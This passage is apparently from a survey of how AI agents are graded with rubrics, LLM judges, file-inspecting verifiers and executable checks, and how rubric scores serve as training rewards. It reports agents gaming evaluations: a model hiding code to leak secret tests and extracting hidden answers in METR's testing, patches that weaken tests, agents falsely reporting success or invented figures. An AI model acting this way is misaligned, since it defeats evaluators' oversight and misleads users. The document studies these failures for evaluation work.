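The judge can also mark a criterion as partly met, for half its weight. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a question about whether social media has done more good than harm. The rubric gives 5 points for covering at least five areas of society and 3 for discussing laws or regulation, and it deducts 4 for sweeping claims about mental health without citations. One report covered the five areas, left out regulation and partly met the criterion for uncited claims. With half credit it earned 5 − 2 = 3 of 8 points, or 0.38. Yes/no verdicts count "partly met" as unmet,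 which removes partial credit for merits and partial penalties for faults, so the same report avoided the deduction and scored 5/8, or 0.63.

With half credit, Google's research agent scored 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. These are 2025 systems, so the types of failure will stay relevant longer than the ranking. Sharma and colleagues attribute 45–50% of the failures to implicit requirements and synthesis together, although their discussion gives the same range for implicit requirements alone. Most of the implicit criteria the agents missed were optional.

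The agents also differed in the number and accuracy of their citations. Google's gave 111 citations, of which 81% were accurate, and Perplexity's gave 31, of which 90% were accurate. Google's therefore had about 90 accurate citations and 21 inaccurate ones, while Perplexity's had about 28 and 3. A reader who needs wide coverage may prefer Google's report, while one who has no time to check the sources may prefer Perplexity's.

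The wording of the criteria also affected the grading. When a language model rewrote the criteria with extra qualifications and examples, the judge's agreement with human graders fell by 19 to 22 macro-F1 points. Adding short examples written by people raised agreement by 1 to 3 points. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the rewriting changed what the criteria meant, which would resemble the problem with phantom criteria.

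*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, contains 100 tasks based on requests to its own research agent. Each task has an average of 39.3 criteria, of which 20.5 assess factual accuracy, 4.8 assess citation quality, and the rest assess depth of analysis and presentation. About a tenth of the criteria have negative weights. Outside medicine, most of these weights lie between −10 and −25, but a dangerous medical recommendation can carry a weight of −500. No positive weight exceeds 20.

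Perplexity's agent came first with 70.5%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with web search at 59.8% and Google's agent at 59.0%. In *ResearchRubrics*, an earlier version of Perplexity's agent had come last of three. The new result calls for caution because the tasks came from Perplexity's users and its staff took part in the final review. But some of the design worked against its agent. The team started from requests that had left users dissatisfied and sent about 45% of the tasks back for revision because Perplexity's agent had scored above 90% on them.

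Evidence needs separate criteria because a report can be accurate without showing where its claims come from. *DREAM* (2026) compared three open-source research agents. Tongyi Deep Research came second on factual accuracy with 55.09 but scored only 1.03 for citations, because it rarely cited a specific source for a claim.

### Should the route count?

*ResearchRubrics* and *DRACO* grade only the report, not the searches behind it, while *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) checks the agent's whole trajectory for hallucinations. The survey by Chen and colleagues also distinguishes rubrics for the output from rubrics for the process. Its main motivation for grading the process is spurious reasoning, where a flawed path leads to a correct answer.

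Agents can also reach the right answer by a faulty method, as in the lucky reading of the library chart. In an example from Rosset and colleagues, an agent must find the highest-ranked hockey team in the NHL's Western Conference, but it checks only the Central Division and not the Pacific. Its answer is right if the best team happens to play in the Central Division, but the same method would give a wrong answer in a season when the best team plays in the Pacific. The Universal Verifier treats the incomplete search as a failure even when the answer is right. Grading the agent's steps also catches harmful shortcuts, such as cancelling the old flight before checking for a new one.

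Whoever writes criteria for an agent's actions has to imagine how a good agent would proceed, but an agent may find another way that works. Rosset and colleagues list "not using available filters" among the avoidable errors. An agent that reads all twelve listings on a page and picks the cheapest would get the right result, but it could lose points for not using a filter. Stronger agents may find methods the rubric writer didn't think of more often.

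People also disagree more about an agent's process than about its outcome. In a study by Rosset and colleagues, two people graded each of 103 runs. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.57 for outcome and 0.45 for process, and it fell to 0.36 when the process verdict came from applying the 0.8 threshold to their rubric scores. This lower agreement makes process scores a weaker basis for ranking agents, even if they contain useful information.

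If process and outcome are scored separately, an agent that gets around an obstacle by an unexpected route may lose process points but can still get credit for a successful outcome. Criteria for the route are easiest to defend when the user cares about the step itself, such as getting permission to pay, taking an action that can't be undone, or providing evidence for a claim. The case for them is weaker for other steps, such as using a filter.

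### How to count a task solved by cheating

A rule about how an agent may act can change a measurement more than any difference between models. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The tests don't use the kind of rubrics described here, but they also require deciding whether a good result counts if the agent got it in a forbidden way.

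METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, although it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect the rate.

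| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. The choice also changes the model's rank. It is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos at 11.3 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, but it would be far ahead of both at 270 hours.

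METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, so an estimate of 270 hours is weak evidence about the model's performance on tasks of that length. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

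If the cheating attempts are left out, the model's own conduct determines which attempts METR drops, so the exclusion isn't a neutral compromise. Dropping a conditional criterion that doesn't apply is different, because whether the organic-blueberry criterion applies depends on stock levels. The exclusion left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

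METR's standard rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, suits someone who wants to know how often the model will do the work as instructed. It is less suitable for measuring what the model can do, because an attempt that cheated doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting such attempts as successes wouldn't solve this problem.

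## What must a grader see to judge an agent's work?

Suppose a club treasurer asks an agent to enter twelve receipts in a spreadsheet, add a total, save the file and email it to the chair. The agent replies that it has done all of this. A grader that sees only the reply can check whether it is clear, but not whether the chair received the email. Graders of agents use five main kinds of evidence, and none is enough to check every criterion.

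| Evidence | A criterion it can settle | A criterion it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's final message | Tells the treasurer the total | The email went out |
| The trajectory, read as text | Adds up the receipts before sending the email | The finished sheet is easy to read |
| Selected screenshots | The open sheet shows a total under the last receipt | The saved file contains the total |
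| Text extracted from files | The file lists all twelve receipts | The total is a formula that updates when a receipt changes |
| Direct inspection of files and environment state | The formula covers all twelve rows, and the email is in the "sent" folder | The agent asked for permission before sending |

Only the final message shows a grader what the agent told the user, though it is weak evidence of what the agent did. Rosset and colleagues collected one run in which the agent had to find the neighbourhood maps for Brooklyn on the website of New York's transit authority. The agent opened the right page and extracted the names of the maps, but left them out of its reply. One human grader at first gave it credit because the trajectory looked right.

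### Matching screenshots to criteria

A web agent can produce dozens of screenshots, most of them irrelevant to any given criterion. The WebVoyager benchmark's grader, which doesn't use a rubric, gets the agent's final answer and all the screenshots in a single prompt, or only the last 30 screenshots if there are too many. WebJudge, a later grader that also doesn't use a rubric, picks the screenshots most relevant to the task as a whole and adds the list of actions, but leaves out the final answer because the agent may have made it up.

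The Universal Verifier selects screenshots separately for each criterion:

1. A model scores the agent on the rubric using only the text of its actions.
2. A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion. This produces a grid with a row for each screenshot and a column for each criterion.
3. For each criterion, the verifier keeps the few screenshots with the highest ratings. If two are tied, it prefers the later one, which is more likely to show the current state.
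4. A model notes what each of these screenshots shows about its criterion, and then scores the rubric again with this evidence.

In the face-wash task, one screenshot scored 10 for identifying the product that the magazines recommend and 0 on every other criterion. The last screenshot scored 0 for identifying the product, 6 for finding it on Amazon and 10 for progress towards the checkout. A grader that selects screenshots for the whole task could end up with several shop pages and no magazine page, but the grid ensures that every criterion gets its own evidence.

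Scoring the rubric twice, first without the screenshots and then with them, helps expose invented claims. A judge that sees the screenshots from the start may fill in what the agent failed to establish. A difference between the two scores prompts a closer look, and where a claim conflicts with a screenshot, the verifier relies on the screenshot. In one case, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the abstract on its screen gave 2.8%.

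This method takes many model calls. A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65 calls, 47 of them to rate the screenshots. A small model can do the rating, and the calls can run in parallel.

### How often do graders pass a failed run?

AgentRewardBench (Lù and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of such graders. It contains 1,302 runs by web agents, each labeled by experts. According to Rosset and colleagues' summary of its main result, no language-model judge had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the runs that a judge passed had failed. Some of the expert labels may also be too generous. An annotator on Rosset's team rechecked 30 runs labeled "success" and rejected eight. In one, the agent was supposed to find the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a screenshot of a phone.

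Rosset and colleagues built a test, CUAVerifierBench, from 246 runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and annotators hired through Browserbase labelled the other 106, with at least two people per run. Both groups judged process and outcome separately. The next table compares the graders with the human verdicts on outcome. The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that the grader passed, and the false negative rate is the share of successful runs that it failed.

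| Grader and model | In-house: kappa | False positives | False negatives | External: kappa | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
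| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier almost never passes a failed run, and its newer model explains only part of this. When the team ran the two older graders on GPT-5.2, the graders passed fewer failed runs, but in most cases they also rejected more of the successful runs, and their kappa stayed well below the Universal Verifier's.

But the Universal Verifier rejects about a third of the successful runs. If an agent succeeded in 50 of 100 runs, then at the error rates from the in-house set, the original WebVoyager grader would report roughly 60 successes and the Universal Verifier roughly 35. The Universal Verifier is therefore better suited to choosing runs for training, where a false success teaches the agent a mistake, than to estimating how often an agent succeeds. The outcome scores it gave GPT-5, such as 39.9% on WebTailBench,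 may be too low.

Both kappas for the Universal Verifier probably overstate its agreement with human annotators. The developers used the in-house runs to improve the verifier over 32 rounds of experiments, so these runs are not an independent test. The external annotators first labeled each run on their own, then saw the verifier's verdict and could change their label. The 0.58 in the table comes from the labels they gave after seeing the verdict. With their initial labels, kappa was 0.39 and the verifier rejected 62% of the runs they had labeled successes.

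Some of the changed labels were real corrections. One annotator had passed a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, but changed the verdict after the verifier identified a cheaper one in the same list of results. Of the 34 outcome verdicts that changed, 31 went from success to failure after the verifier found a fault. Still, nobody can tell how many annotators recognized a mistake and how many deferred to the verifier. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. That holds for the second set of labels, but with the first set the two annotators' kappa with each other was 0.57, well above the verifier's 0.39.

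### VeriCUA reads the live machine

A screenshot of a note-taking app can show a finished note that the agent never saved, so a grader has to look for the note in the phone's storage. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier from Google and the University of Hong Kong that does this. After the agent stops, VeriCUA checks which apps, folders and databases exist on the machine, then writes its rubric. The Universal Verifier writes its rubric before seeing the run. VeriCUA instead requires every mandatory criterion to follow from the user's instruction, and uses what it finds on the machine only to decide where to look.

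VeriCUA then chooses its checks one at a time, using each result to help decide the next. It can take a new screenshot, read a file or query a database. It can use the agent's message that the task is complete to choose a check, but not to satisfy a criterion. It marks a criterion as met after one confirmation from stored data, and as unmet after two separate checks contradict it. If the evidence establishes neither, the criterion remains unknown, and VeriCUA may decline to give a verdict on the run.

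In one test on an Android phone, the user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three and reported success. Both other graders in the comparison passed the run, but VeriCUA found the extra videos in the phone's media store.

Sun and colleagues tested VeriCUA on simulated Android phones, on desktop computers (OSWorld) and on scientific software (ScienceBoard). One competing grader was a model that saw the instruction and the final screenshot. The other was a program that a model wrote for each task without first exploring the machine.

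| Test | False positives: final screenshot | False positives: generated program | False positives: VeriCUA | Runs on which VeriCUA gave a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

The evaluation counts runs without a verdict as failures, which keeps VeriCUA's false positives down. VeriCUA still had the highest overall accuracy on all three tests, at 90.5%, 79.5% and 86.4%. The best competing figures were 82.4%, 75.9% and 76.9%. The screenshot judge is a weak baseline because it sees only the final image, which leaves out most of the run.

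Better evidence for reading stored data comes from comparing VeriCUA with a version that could only look at the screen. On the Android tasks, the screen-only version reached a verdict on 45% of the runs and the full version on 82%, and each wrongly passed three failed runs. All of the full version's additional correct verdicts relied on a file or an app's stored data.

Most of this advantage disappears when the grader has only a recording and can't inspect the machine. On OSReward, a set of 1,019 recorded runs with human labels, VeriCUA using Gemini 3 Flash judged 87.2% of the runs correctly, while a single call to the same model with the benchmark's own instructions reached 87.0%. On the 284 hardest recordings, VeriCUA scored 70.4% and the single call scored 57.0%, but a single call to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 reached 69.7%. VeriCUA used about 350,000 tokens per recording, so a single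 call to a stronger model may be the simpler choice when only a recording is available.

### Four ways to grade a banker's files

Other agents deliver files. A junior investment banker's task might require a spreadsheet valuation and a slide deck that presents it, so the grader has to check that the two agree. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared graders on such work in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*. The team, mostly from Handshake AI Research, also built Gandalf, the verifier that performed best.

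The BankerVerifierBench dataset has 24 tasks from the agent benchmark BankerToolBench and 2,464 criteria, about 100 per task. Each task comes with one agent's run. Two practising investment bankers opened the files themselves and marked every criterion as met or unmet. They agreed on 92.1% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.82, and a senior reviewer settled the rest.

The bankers marked 66.3% of the criteria as met. The team calculates F1 for the verdict "unmet", so a grader that passed everything would score 0. The four verifiers differ mainly in the evidence they use:

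- AutoRubric, which has no connection with the image method of the same name, reads the trajectory and never opens the files.
- Archipelago compares the files before and after the run and grades the text it extracts from those that changed.
- Agent-as-a-Judge finds and reads files by following a fixed workflow.
- Gandalf is itself an agent. It works in the environment where the run took place, and for each criterion it decides which files to open and what code to run.

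The next table shows the results with Gemini 3 Flash as the model in all four. It includes a second dataset, OpenClaw, with 24 personal-assistant tasks and 396 criteria. The cost is for grading all 24 tasks once.

| Verifier | Banking: wrong verdicts | Banking: cost | OpenClaw: wrong verdicts | OpenClaw: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 9.2% | $9.81 | 5.3% | $7.68 |
| Archipelago | 10.3% | $46.73 | 21.8% | $1.53 |
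| AutoRubric | 11.1% | $80.92 | 7.6% | $1.43 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 18.5% | $53.25 | 19.8% | $12.12 |

On the banking tasks, Gandalf had an F1 of 0.864 and Archipelago had 0.852, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Gandalf was clearly ahead, at 0.892 to 0.765.

The difference in cost comes more from how the verifiers group the criteria than from what they look at. Gandalf grades about half of a task's criteria in one session, so it can open a spreadsheet once and use it for many verdicts. AutoRubric sends the whole trajectory again for every criterion. With GPT-5.4 this cost $189 for one task, and the team stopped the test. When Gandalf graded four criteria per session, its cost rose from about $10 to $72, more than Archipelago's, and its F1 was 0.870. Sixteen criteria per session gave the best F1, 0.880, for $26.

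### Layout, linked values and sent messages

Dücker and colleagues sorted the criteria by the kind of check they require. The figures below are percentages of wrong verdicts.

| Kind of check | Criteria | Gandalf | Archipelago | Agent-as-a-Judge | AutoRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking: a value matches the brief or source | 399 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| Banking: layout and style | 406 | 16.1 | 16.2 | 25.0 | 17.0 |
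| Banking: a value agrees across sheets or files | 227 | 15.4 | 14.5 | 28.8 | 14.1 |
| OpenClaw: a value agrees across places | 20 | 10.0 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| OpenClaw: required statements and messages | 66 | 13.6 | 34.8 | 30.3 | 17.2 |

Opening the files helped Gandalf surprisingly little with layout. It made almost as many layout mistakes as AutoRubric, which never saw a finished slide, possibly because the agents build their slides with code and the trajectory already records many of the fonts and positions. A program can read the same properties from the file, but neither the file's properties nor the trajectory directly shows whether a crowded slide is readable.

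Tracing a figure across files was also hard for every verifier. If a slide gives a company's value, the verifier may have to find the same figure in a spreadsheet and follow its formula through other tabs. Gandalf can do this in principle, but it did slightly worse than the two verifiers that don't open the original files, so access to those files doesn't ensure that a verifier traces the figure all the way to its source.

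The OpenClaw tasks involve calendars, bookings and messages, and many criteria concern what the agent's tools changed. On these tasks, Archipelago fell from second place to last by error rate, while AutoRubric rose from third to second. A sent message may leave nothing in the extracted files, but the trajectory records the call that sent it. Archipelago rejected about half of the criteria that people had marked as met, apparently because it treated missing evidence as failure.

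F1 understates this failure because most OpenClaw criteria are unmet, so a grader that rejected everything would still score 0.747. Archipelago, which rejects too much, scored 0.842 and came third, ahead of Agent-as-a-Judge at 0.827. Gandalf scored 0.955, and AutoRubric scored 0.934 at less than a fifth of Gandalf's cost. A grader that only reads the trajectory may be good enough for an assistant whose work is mostly tool calls.

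### Do guidance and extra tools help?

In the banking test, Gandalf gets written guidance on banking conventions and access to the tools the agent used for market data and company filings. Dücker and colleagues tested it with and without each. F1 was 0.877 with both, 0.881 without the guidance, 0.873 without the tools and 0.877 with neither. None of these differences was large enough to rule out chance.

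The guidance made Gandalf stricter, so Gandalf found more of the real faults but also rejected more correct work, and the two effects cancelled out in F1. The tools may have been redundant, because the agents had already saved much of the data they looked up and many criteria state the expected figure. The tools might be more useful for a criterion such as "uses the latest share price", which doesn't contain the answer.

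In all four versions Gandalf could still open the files and run code, so this experiment doesn't test direct inspection itself. A comparison with RewardKit, which another team developed at the same time, gives better evidence of what matters. RewardKit also sends an agent into the environment to inspect the files. On the banking tasks, it cost 24% to 44% less than Gandalf with four OpenAI models, and Gandalf had a clear lead, of 0.012, with only one of them. Two independent programs with the same basic design performed about equally well, which suggests that the design matters more than Gandalf's details. The similar results also make it less concerning that Gandalf's developers ran the comparison, although outsiders can't check the OpenClaw results because the team hasn't released those tasks.

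The choice of model affects which mistakes a verifier makes. With GPT-6.1-Sol instead of Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf accepted 92 fewer faulty results per pass over the banking tasks but rejected 155 more correct ones. F1 hardly changed, at 0.849. Someone using the verdicts as a training reward might still prefer GPT-6.1-Sol, because it would reward fewer failures.

### When a program grades better than a model

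A program can check some conditions without judgement. If an agent has to type two words into neighbouring cells and puts both into one, a screenshot may look right, but a program that reads the cells finds the error every time. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses such checks in a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. Depending on the application, a check might read a saved file, query a database or retrieve the browser's current state. Each task has about seven checks, and the score is the share that pass.

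The team compared the checks with a language-model judge on 120 runs that people had also graded. The judge read the trajectory and chose which screenshots to look at. The checks matched the human verdict on 113 runs, compared with 95 for the judge. This result favours programs over a judge that looks at screenshots, but it is only weak evidence about a judge like Gandalf, which can run the same kind of code.

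The checking programs, which language models had written, also contained mistakes. In 450 simple trial tasks, Wei and colleagues found 76 cases in which the check was wrong rather than the agent. The checks had passed their own tests, but some relied on wrong assumptions about how an application stores its data. They found these errors by comparing the checks' results with a model's verdicts, and an automatic procedure repaired 68 of them. Before the repairs, the checks agreed with people on 85.2% of the 120 runs, compared with 79.2% for the judge, so most of the final lead came from debugging.

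Even established benchmarks have this problem. VeriCUA passed 28 OSWorld runs that the official checks had failed, and Sun and colleagues estimate that the checks were wrong in about 18 of them.

An executable check works better when the task specifies an exact result and the check can find it in a known place. It also gives the same verdict every time, which is useful when thousands of training attempts need a score. It works less well when the result depends on appearance. In the drawing program Draw.io, a check can confirm that an arrow exists but may not be able to determine whether it connects the right two boxes. Wei and colleagues left 17 tasks out of their benchmark because each had at least one criterion that needed a visual judgement.

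The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (NorthCUA Team, 2026) describes a training system for desktop and web agents that combines the two methods. Executable checks score the agent's attempts during reinforcement learning. When the team collects example runs, an evaluator with its own tools also inspects the trajectory and the open workspace, because the checks don't cover everything.

### Keeping the grader from changing the work

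A grader that can open files and run code can also change the work it is judging. It might save a spreadsheet that the agent left unsaved, or send a message that the agent failed to send while testing whether the messaging tool works. The next check would find evidence that the grader had created.

Gandalf starts only after the agent has finished, and works on a temporary copy of the files under a separate user account with limited rights. In the OpenClaw tasks, it can look up messages and appointments, but the team removed the tools that would create or change them.

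VeriCUA uses a fixed list of read-only commands and rejects any command whose arguments could contain another instruction. To detect changes, it computes a digital fingerprint of the stored data it plans to inspect, both before and after the checks. On Android, it saves a snapshot of the phone when the agent stops, so that every later check can start from the same state. Reading the clipboard changes what is on the screen, so VeriCUA does that last.

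OpenComputer allows one deliberate exception. When the agent stops, the system tries to save the open document in applications where the result has to be on disk, before running the checks. An agent that did the work but forgot to save it can therefore still get full marks. Given the same task, VeriCUA would look for the saved file and could fail the run.

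## Do rubric rewards improve agents, and how are they gamed?

Developers can use rubric scores to get better work from an agent by having it attempt a task several times and keeping the highest-scoring attempt, or by using the scores as rewards in training. If the judge overrates a bad attempt, the first method may deliver that attempt to the user. Training can do more damage because it makes the agent more likely to produce similar attempts.

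### Choosing one patch out of sixteen

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a verifier can choose among candidate software repairs. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source projects, each with hidden tests that a correct repair has to pass. For each problem, a small open model proposed 16 patches (code changes), and a verifier tried to pick the best one without access to the hidden tests.

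One option is to have an agent write new tests and run them on each patch, but this requires a working installation of the project and tests that run without errors. Raghavendra and colleagues instead had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore the project's code and write a rubric with, on average, more than 20 criteria, weighted from 1 to 3. The criteria cover four questions:

- Does the patch change only what it needs to?
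- Does it do what the problem description asks?
- Does it avoid cheating, such as weakening existing tests?
- Will the changed code behave as intended when it runs?

GPT-5 then reads each patch and marks every criterion as met or unmet, without running any code. The next table shows the percentage of problems solved when each method picks one of the 16 patches.

| Method of choosing | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B |
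|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Greatest similarity to the other 15 patches | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Similarity to a patch written by an agent | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| One overall score from a judge, without a rubric | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Rubric written by an agent | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

Choosing with the rubric brings about 60% of the improvement that perfect choice would bring over random choice. The rubric costs $0.29 per problem, compared with $0.52 for the tests. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, so each probably catches some faults the other misses.

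Much of the rubric's advantage depends on Sonnet reading the code before it writes the criteria. When Sonnet wrote them from the problem description alone, the result for Qwen3-32B fell 4.0 points to 36.6%, slightly below the overall score without a rubric, and the result for Qwen3-Coder fell 1.4 points. One criterion written without the code described the file to change only as the one that generates a certain kind of HTML. With access to the code, Sonnet named the file and the class, so the judge had less to guess.

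### When the tests pass but the criteria fail

In one problem, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user saved a figure with a small inset chart and requested tight margins. A patch by Qwen3-32B prevented the crash by treating the inset as a box of zero size. It passed the hidden tests, but Matplotlib now ignored the inset when setting the margins, so the saved figure could still be wrong. The patch failed the criteria that required the inset to keep its position and size.

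To find out how often such objections are useful, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 examine 100 problems. Where a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed criteria as useful. Most of these concerned an unfixed cause or an unhandled special case. The other 46% were of little use, for instance because they required one repair when others would work. GPT-5 had also judged the patches, so this is not an independent check. The projects' own human-written repairs scored only 0.82 on average, mainly because the criteria were too strict about where to change the code.

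The hidden tests are also imperfect. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is at least 82 problems, while the rubric led the judge's overall score by about 18 problems for one model and 20 for the other. All the methods faced the same tests, so the flaws don't obviously favour the rubric, but they make small differences between methods less certain.

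### DR Tulu: criteria that change during training

Raghavendra and colleagues left training for future work. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, used rubric rewards to train a research agent that searches the web and scientific papers and writes reports with citations. They started with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and trained it first on about 16,000 worked examples from GPT-5, then with reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions.

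A fixed rubric can't anticipate everything the agent will find or every bad habit it will develop, so the criteria change during training:

1. Before training, a program searches the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 writes criteria based on the results. These stay in use throughout.
2. At each training step, the agent writes several reports on the same question. GPT-4.1 compares them and adds positive criteria for strengths that the rubric misses and negative criteria for common faults. One such fault is copying passages word for word so that the citations look accurate.
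3. GPT-4.1-mini scores each report on each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward is the rubric score, with separate rewards for format, searching and citations.
4. The system drops added criteria on which all the reports score the same, and keeps a limited number of those with the largest spread.

The average score on four long-answer benchmarks rose from 53.9 after training on worked examples to 65.6 after reinforcement learning. The gains ranged from 6.4 points on general research questions to 16.0 on scientific literature. OpenAI's much larger research agent averaged 64.9, although some of its scores come from samples of 100 questions.

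All four benchmarks use rubrics, so part of the gain could come from learning to write for a rubric. Short factual questions with known answers are a more independent test. The agent's average on three sets of such questions rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, even though reinforcement learning used only questions that call for long answers. Most of that gain came from one set, WebWalkerQA, where accuracy rose from 31.9% to 39.0%.

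Changing the criteria during training explains only a small part of the improvement. Without the added criteria, the average was up to 2 points lower, though the gap widened as training went on. In a shorter experiment with fixed criteria, the average rose from 54.7 to 56.7 when the criteria were based on search results and to 55.6 when a model wrote them from memory. Using one general rubric for all questions barely changed it, at 54.8. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher reward during training did not always mean a higher benchmark score.

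### Agents that work in simulated companies

In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to handle customer support for a fictional computer-parts shop. Their employer, Surge AI, simulated the shop with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools for work such as searching orders and processing returns. Experts wrote the tasks and criteria, one of which requires the agent to say that a customer's power supply is too weak for the graphics card.

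The reward is the fraction of criteria the agent meets. Partial credit matters in training because few attempts meet every criterion, but an agent passes a benchmark task only if it meets them all. Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a large open model, on 1,000 tasks with 16 attempts each, and tested it on 150 other tasks and three outside benchmarks.

| Test | What it covers | Before (%) | After (%) |
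|---|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft, new tasks | support for the simulated shop | 25.4 | 36.8 |
| BFCL, parallel calls | calling several tools at once | 91.0 | 95.5 |
| BFCL, simple calls | calling one tool | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| τ²-Bench Retail | customer service in another shop | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| Toolathlon | long tasks in 32 applications | 18.8 | 25.6 |

The best evidence of transfer comes from Toolathlon. Its tasks include managing servers and grading coursework, and it checks results by running code, so the agent can't score well just by satisfying CoreCraft's judge. The number of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19 out of 108.

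These results show that training in the simulated shop helped, but they don't isolate the effect of the rubric, because Mehta and colleagues did not train the same model with a simpler reward, such as 1 for a fully correct reply and 0 otherwise.

*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) describes a reward for small agents that use tools and sometimes have to ask the user for missing information. A language model turns each task's intended workflow into a rubric of subgoals, necessary exchanges with the user, and forbidden behaviour. The reward is:

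r = V · (G + Q) / 2

G is the share of subgoals the agent completed, and Q is the share of necessary exchanges it had. V is 0 if the agent did anything forbidden and 1 otherwise. Suppose an agent has three subgoals (checking the logs, verifying a database and undoing a faulty change) and has to ask the user one question. If it asks the question and completes two of the three subgoals, it earns (0.67 + 1)/2, or 0.83. If it also deletes records that the rubric lists as off-limits, it earns 0.

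*Agent-World* (2026) uses executable checks instead of rubric rewards. It collects databases and tools from the web and generates tasks whose results a program can verify. During training, it identifies skills the agent lacks and creates more tasks that require them. These new tasks keep the training difficult, as new criteria do in DR Tulu.

### One score for a long run

Ordinary GRPO gives the same advantage to everything the agent writes during a run. *CompoWorld* (2026), which trains agents on tasks that span several environments, does the same. Suppose the treasurer's agent enters all twelve receipts correctly but sends the file to the wrong address. Training reinforces both the correct entries and the wrong address if the run scored better than the other attempts, and discourages both if it scored worse.

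Over many runs, some of this noise cancels out, because correct entries should appear more often in good runs than in bad ones. But in a longer run, more actions share a single score, so the agent needs more attempts to learn which of them mattered.

*AdaRubric* (2026) proposes scoring every step from 1 to 5 on several dimensions chosen for the task, and rating how relevant the step is to each dimension. This gives more precise feedback but takes many more judgements. A 40-step run with five dimensions needs 200 scores. Finer credit doesn't necessarily help much, and it added little in Tian and colleagues' experiments with images.

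Another problem arises when developers add process and outcome scores together, because an attempt that fails can still earn a good reward for looking careful. *PAPO* (2026) addresses this by normalizing the two scores separately. It compares the outcome scores of all attempts in the group, but compares process scores only among the correct ones. The advantage is the sum of the two results:

A = A_outcome + A_process

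The following invented group has two correct and two incorrect attempts. The example applies the usual GRPO formula to both parts.

| Attempt | Outcome | Process score | Advantage if one reward averages both | Advantage with PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.9 | +1.07 | +1.57 |
| 2 | correct | 0.5 | +0.50 | +0.16 |
| 3 | incorrect | 0.9 | −0.36 | −0.87 |
| 4 | incorrect | 0.3 | −1.21 | −0.87 |

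With a single averaged reward, attempt 3 gets a much milder penalty than attempt 4 because its process looks better. If all four attempts were incorrect, the averaged reward would reinforce the most convincing one, while PAPO would reinforce none. But PAPO still gives each attempt a single total, so it can't identify the email address as the mistake.

*Agent-R²* (2026) trains a small model to produce files for office work and rewards it only for the finished files. A judge compares these files with a rubric and reference files, and the agent isn't penalized for failed tool calls. This is meant to avoid teaching the agent to prefer certain tools, a concern similar to the earlier objection to criteria about using a website's filters.

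### How models learn to exploit a judge's mistakes

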